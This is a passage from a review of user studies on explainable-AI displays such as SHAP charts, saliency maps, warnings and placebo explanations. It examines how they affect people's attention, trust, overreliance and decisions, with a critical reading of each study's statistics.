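|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effects | 49% | 56% | 40% |

People did worse with the force plot, especially if they saw it first, and rated it less informative. For the first house, the bar chart and the waterfall plot did not differ significantly on any type of question. People did slightly better with the waterfall plot for the second house, perhaps because they had learned from the first chart.

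Collaris and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 279 people, to test whether poor design had limited how well the advanced charts worked. They reversed the waterfall plot so that it read from top to bottom and moved the positive attributions in the force plot to the right. Neither change clearly improved people's answers. The force plot no longer looked much worse than the others, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

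The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and worked about as well as waterfall plots. Bar charts are a reasonable default, but the experiments don't show that the two charts are equally good. The researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small advantage for the waterfall plot on questions about combined effects. They suggest that the effort of reading the waterfall plot's extra information cancelled out its benefit, but they didn't measure that effort directly.

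When the researchers asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants expected it to rise or fall, although SHAP attributions alone can't show this. Some of the borrowers in the credit-card interviews had made the same mistake, and none of the charts prevented it.

Collaris and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in a bar chart that shows, on request, how the attributions add up. Most readers would then see the main result first, and those who needed the calculation could still find it. They leave this design and global charts, such as the beeswarm plot, to future work.

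### A warning about unusual apartments

The experiment that comes closest to testing the causal effect of emphasis used apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) first found that showing people a model's formula could make them worse at catching its mistakes. In two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, those who saw the formula corrected an inflated price less than those who didn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

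In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. The researchers thought that estimating first might have led people to inspect each apartment more closely. It might also have given them a different starting figure for their final estimates, so the researchers designed a fourth experiment to test the role of attention more directly.

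Researchers randomly assigned 800 people to see a model's formula or not, and to receive a warning about unusual apartments or not. The model predicted apartment prices in New York from floor area and number of bathrooms, adding $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers invented two of the apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, though few buyers would pay that much for them.

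The warning appeared in red beside these two apartments. It said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked people to take this into account. All groups saw the same apartments and predictions.

| Comparison | Result for the two unusual apartments |
|---|---|
| Warning or no warning | People who saw the warning moved further from the model's inflated prices |
| Formula or no formula, without the warning | People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices |
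| Formula or no formula, with the warning | No significant difference |

People could see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms without the warning. This supports the idea that information on the screen can have no effect on a judgement until something draws attention to it. It also suggests that adding a formula can make existing information easier to miss.

The evidence that the warning removed the formula's harmful effect is less clear. Among people who saw the warning, the groups with and without the formula were almost identical for one apartment. For the smaller apartment, the difference was still in the original direction (p = 0.10). The planned tests were run separately for people with and without the warning, and did not directly test whether the warning narrowed the gap.

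As well as emphasising two numbers, the warning told people that the combination was unusual and that they should act on it. Some may have already noticed the three bathrooms but assumed that the model had allowed for them. The instruction could then have changed their estimates without making them notice anything new. An experiment that only coloured the two numbers red would separate the effect of drawing attention to them from the effect of the instruction.

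Nobody saw the warning beside an ordinary apartment, so people might have moved away from the model's price for any apartment with a red message. A designer would need to know whether a warning helps people find errors or just makes them suspicious. The experiment also measured price estimates, not beliefs about which features the model relied on. It makes attention a plausible explanation for what happened with the beeswarm plot, but it doesn't show that the developers failed to notice the plot's long tails.

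Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software could detect unusual cases and alert users to them, or hide a model's formula until users ask for it. Such an alert can only point out problems the software detects. In the apartment experiment, the researchers already knew where the model was wrong and based the warning on that knowledge.

### Noticing a feature without understanding the model

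Even an explanation that directs people's attention may do little to help them predict a model's behaviour. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) showed this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a neural network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they could study 12 similar examples and the network's answers. Half also saw saliency maps for the examples, but not for the picture they had to judge.

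Participants listed features they thought affected the network. The researchers separated features a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, from general attributes such as brightness and background.

| Measure | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed features that a map could highlight | 54.6% | 83.9% |
| Correct predictions of the network's output | 55.1% | 60.7% |

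The maps had a large effect on what people mentioned, but improved their predictions by less than one picture out of 14. That improvement was only just significant (p = 0.045). People's confidence in their predictions didn't change significantly and remained fairly low.

The rise in highlighted features doesn't show that people had identified what the network relied on, because Alqaraawi and colleagues counted features that a map could highlight, whether or not the network used them. The maps may even have distracted people from brightness or contrast, which can affect the network but don't belong to any one part of a picture.

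The maps were also least useful when the network had missed an animal, because they usually highlighted very little and couldn't show the feature whose absence had caused the error. Participants in all groups overestimated how often the network was right. They predicted that it would be right in 67% of cases, but it was right on 43% of the pictures.

Someone may correctly learn from several maps that the network responds to a horse's legs, but still not know whether it will recognise a horse whose legs are hidden by long grass.

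## Whether displayed information changes decisions

If a developer sees that capital loss ranks much higher by range than by mean absolute attribution in the census income model, she has a reason to check the records for errors. She may still decide not to check them, and that may be the right decision.

### From display to action

The developer will check the records only if she notices that the ranks differ, understands what the difference means, believes it, judges that it matters for her task, and acts on that judgement.

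| Step | How it can fail | What would detect the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | She looks only at the first ranking | Eye tracking, or asking her where capital loss came in each list |
| Understood | She thinks that a large range means a large effect on everyone | A question whose answer the chart determines |
| Believed | She suspects a fault in the software that made the chart | Her stated certainty before and after she sees the chart |
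| Judged relevant | She thinks that a few odd cases don't matter for her task | Asking her what finding would change her plans |
| Acted on | She means to check the records but never does | A log of what she does, compared with people who didn't see the chart |

Researchers who record only the final action can't tell which step failed. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, the chart leads to action about a third of the time, because $0.8^5\approx 0.33$. Perfecting any one step would raise this to 41%. People can also skip steps, for example by accepting a recommendation because it comes with a chart they haven't read.

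Some recent experiments measure belief and action separately. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants choose an option and rate their confidence in it. They then see an AI's advice, rate their confidence in the advice, and may change their choice. A participant who rates the advice highly but keeps their own answer has confidence in the advice but hasn't acted on it.

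*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AI systems, measures how advice affects decisions in two ways. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their answer to match the AI's. Because this counts good and bad switches alike, the researchers also record how often the final answer is right when a person and the AI initially disagreed.

### When a change in certainty need not change a decision

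Suppose that checking capital loss for a data error costs the developer 1 unit of effort, and missing an error costs 5. If $p$ is her probability that there is an error, not checking has an expected cost of $5p$. She should check when

$$5p>1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>0.2 .$$

| Probability of an error | Expected cost of not checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | Check |
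| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | Check |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Don't check |

If a chart lowers her probability from 0.6 to 0.4, she should still check the records, even though her certainty has changed considerably. If it lowers her probability to 0.1, she should leave them alone. A much smaller change, from 0.22 to 0.18, would also reverse the decision. Someone who doesn't change their decision may therefore still have used the information, and researchers can't tell without knowing the costs and how sure the person was.

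The threshold of 0.2 assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of all errors, checking is worthwhile only above 0.4.

Many experiments ask a yes-or-no question and treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which puts the threshold for changing an answer at 50% certainty. A participant whose certainty falls from 90% to 60% after she reads an explanation should therefore keep her answer. In the data, she would look the same as someone who ignored the explanation.

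### How closely people read explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at grades and background data and made a first choice. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the students, and made a final choice. One group saw no explanations. The others saw local feature importance as coloured cells in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

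The researchers planned to compare these formats but found that many participants had barely looked at them. In 44.8% of cases, people made their final choice in under five seconds. One explanation in the bar-chart and text groups contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of people didn't follow it.

This test probably underestimates how much people read. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them. Some people may also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Spillner and colleagues accept that the test was too well hidden to show whether people took the task seriously.

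Accuracy rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after, about the same as the AI's accuracy alone. People were right 75.1% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20, perhaps because they spent longer on hard cases.

People took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't, which suggests that they paid more attention when its answer surprised them. They took 1.9 times as long with coloured cells as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text.

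When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The table shows how often different groups switched.

| Participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| No experience of AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience of AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experience of AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without experience of AI, but hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with experience did better with text explanations, though not with bar charts. Spillner and colleagues didn't run statistical tests on these smaller groups, so the differences between them are only suggestive.

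They did test the overall effect of format on switching. The paper describes people as 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text explanation as with none, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. It would raise a 36% chance of switching to 79%, about double. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7.

A more basic problem is that the groups differed in more than the format of their explanations. The no-explanation and coloured-cell groups took part in a first round, for which the researchers wrote the AI's suggestions and then worked out importance scores to fit. The bar-chart and text groups took part later, with a real model and SHAP attributions. People in the later groups may have switched more often because the SHAP explanations were more convincing, whatever their format.

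### What people say they put first

In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people decided whether to approve eight loans. Some worked without an AI, some saw an AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest saw these and one of four kinds of explanation. The 192 people who saw explanations ranked the applicant's details, the explanation and the information about the AI by how much each had mattered to each decision.

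People put the applicant's details first. Overall, the explanation came second and the AI information third, but this order is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the results for each half of the loans. In the half where the AI was confident, the AI information came second. In the other half, the AI information and the explanation did not differ significantly.

People's choices also fit poorly with a ranking that puts AI information last. The odds that they agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when it was confident, and they found those decisions easier. The loans themselves may explain some of this, because a clear application can make both a person and a model confident. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy in this experiment, since it was right on only two of the four loans where it was confident and on three of the other four.

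A person's own ranking is therefore weak evidence of what changed her mind. To find out, researchers would have to show the same loan with different confidence figures or explanations and compare the decisions.

Cau and Spano expected SHAP explanations to make people more accurate than the other kinds of help, but found no significant effect. According to the abstract, counterfactuals improved accuracy overall. In the planned analysis, however, their effect also missed significance, with a p-value of 0.015 against a threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests.

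### Local and model-wide explanations

The same researchers then combined some of the loan data with data from an experiment on screening job applicants. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) uses decisions by 242 people to compare local explanations with what they call model-centric ones.

When the AI was right, people with local explanations made more correct decisions. The regression implies these chances of a correct decision:

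| AI's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

These figures cover only cases in which the AI was right, so deciding correctly meant following the AI. Local explanations may have helped people recognise good advice, or they may only have made any advice more persuasive.

Cases in which the AI was wrong would help distinguish between these possibilities, but the evidence from them is thin. Cau and Spano looked at 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. They report that local explanations reduced overreliance from 28% to 11% among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, and increased it from 17% to 24% among people who do. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also don't match the paper's regression table, which implies a fall from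 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80% for the job-screening task. The direction is the same, but the figures are too uncertain to base a tool's design on.

The loan task was also a poor test of model-wide explanations. Its "model-centric" explanation was a rule that the software generated for the loan on the screen, such as a set of conditions under which the model nearly always approves. The rule also covers other cases that meet those conditions, but it doesn't summarise the whole model.

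### Telling people about a model's limitations

A designer could instead warn people about a model before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Participants judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each came with a score for the prediction, a score for its reliability and a saliency map.

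Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and its explanation, although the lesion was the same.

For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. People who had learned about the limitations gave significantly different ratings from people who had seen no examples, but not consistently across the measures. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people who had seen one example of each kind without the demonstration. A separate check suggested that they had understood the limitations, so a lack of understanding probably doesn't explain the weak effect.

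Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases participants saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated participants' trust was, compared with about 3% for the introduction.

Much of that difference may come from how the researchers measured calibration. They compared people's trust ratings with benchmarks, most of which reflected the AI's accuracy on the set each person saw. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would appear well calibrated and people whose AI was right half the time would not, even if nobody had noticed any difference. The set and the introduction accounted for nearly the same share of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

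Participants' calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, but they were never told which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The warning barely changed their trust, but the experiment didn't measure its effect on decisions because participants made none about the lesions. Someone who still trusts a prediction may be more willing to see a doctor after learning that a blurred photograph could have altered it.

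### Placebo explanations

If people choose differently after seeing an explanation, they may be responding to its content or just to its presence. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter tested this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) with a placebo, a bar chart of random importance scores. They asked 796 people which of two models, one trained on New York Airbnb listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, would predict New York prices more accurately.

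Each person made ten comparisons using charts that looked alike. The charts showed the placebo, SHAP attributions, or the weights from ridge or lasso regression, two simple models that add up weighted features.

| Share of correct answers | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 features | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| With 27 features | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
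| Overall | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

People can't learn anything from random scores, yet the placebo group, which saw only such scores as explanations, was right 60% of the time with 27 features. The researchers suggest this was probably because the screen also showed each model's error for one listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have given the right answer in five of ten comparisons with 19 features and six of ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the placebo results. SHAP's 69.5% was about 9 points higher than the placebo result, but without the placebo group it would have looked like an improvement of nearly 20 points over guessing.

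The ridge and lasso results are weaker evidence against those charts than they appear. With 19 features, the two ridge models had accuracy scores of 0.448 and 0.440, so there was almost no difference for people to detect. The two models behind the SHAP charts differed much more, which may partly explain SHAP's advantage. The experiment supports using placebos more strongly than it supports choosing one kind of chart over another. Spillner and colleagues' study had no placebo group, so it can't show whether a text's content persuaded the people who switched after seeing it.

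*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) also found no benefit from local explanations, even without a placebo. The explanations improved neither people's accuracy nor the calibration of their trust. However, the reported test implies only 27 people in three groups, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

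One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements so that people think harder. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how each would change the carbohydrates and flavour.

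| Design | What people had to do |
|---|---|
| Decide first | Choose without help, then see the advice and choose again |
| On request | Click a button to see the advice |
| Wait | Wait 30 seconds for the advice |

Taken together, these designs led to significantly less overreliance than showing the advice and explanation at once. They didn't eliminate it, since people still followed wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so those least inclined to check the advice may benefit least.

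Later results are mixed. Cau and Spano report no significant reduction in overreliance in an experiment that offered explanations on request. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier work, three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Deciding first can also make people stick to a wrong answer. Spillner and colleagues found that people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it. Their results imply that the odds of switching fell by about 13% with each doubling of that time. People who took longer may have become attached to their answer or had better reasons for it. In the same study, when a person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the person kept their answer about half the time.

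Someone who decides before seeing the AI's answer does the whole task without help every time, so she gives up any time the AI could have saved her. This lost time is easy to underestimate. It may be acceptable for a doctor or loan officer with a few difficult cases a day, but probably not for somebody sorting hundreds of simple ones.

### Prompting a comparison

A tool can also prompt people to consider an alternative. The developer might see a note that two rankings disagree about capital loss and have to say which one matters for her task before she continues. This would help if she hadn't noticed the difference or hadn't thought about its relevance, but not if she had misunderstood what a range is.

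There is little direct evidence on prompts that ask people to consider why an AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says that earlier researchers reduced overreliance this way and cites Buçinca and colleagues, but none of their three designs included that question. The nearest evidence comes from Reingold and colleagues' opposing explanations, which reduced overreliance without making people more accurate, and from the red warning about unusual apartments, which moved people's estimates away from inflated prices.

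A prompt adds reading and thinking to every case where it appears. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort, reduce performance and lower trust. The developers in Okeson and colleagues' study were already worried about the time needed to compare four rankings. Showing a prompt only when the rankings disagree strongly would add less work, but somebody has to choose how large a disagreement should trigger it.

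### Giving detail only when it could change the choice

A tool could also leave out any detail that wouldn't affect the decision. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 0.4 chance of an error in the capital loss data, which is high enough that she plans to check the records. If seeing a plot of the individual cases first could only change that probability to 0.3 or 0.5, she would check the records either way, so the plot would have no value for this decision.

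Suppose instead that the plot has a 40% chance of lowering her probability to 0.1 and a 60% chance of raising it to 0.6. In the first case she would skip the check and expect to lose 0.5, and in the second she would check at a cost of 1. Her expected cost with the plot is

$$0.4\times 0.5+0.6\times 1=0.8 ,$$

compared with 1 without it. The plot is worth reading if it takes her less than 0.2 units of effort, or a fifth of the effort of checking the records.

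None of these experiments tested a tool that makes this calculation, but several results are consistent with the idea behind it. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Wang and colleagues' wine tasters took longer when they saw the uncertainty of each attribution, but their decisions were no better. Spillner and colleagues' participants already spent less time on suggestions that matched their first choice.

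Leaving out detail can also remove information people need to catch a mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied on wrong answers less when shown partial solutions than when shown no explanation, and least when shown complete solutions. A tool would also need information about the developer's costs and how sure she is, which it could get only by asking her or inferring it from her behaviour.

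It is especially risky to assume that a person who agrees with a model needs no more detail. A tool that showed the explanation only when a loan officer disagreed with the model would save her time on most applications, but it would not show the explanation when she and the model were both wrong.
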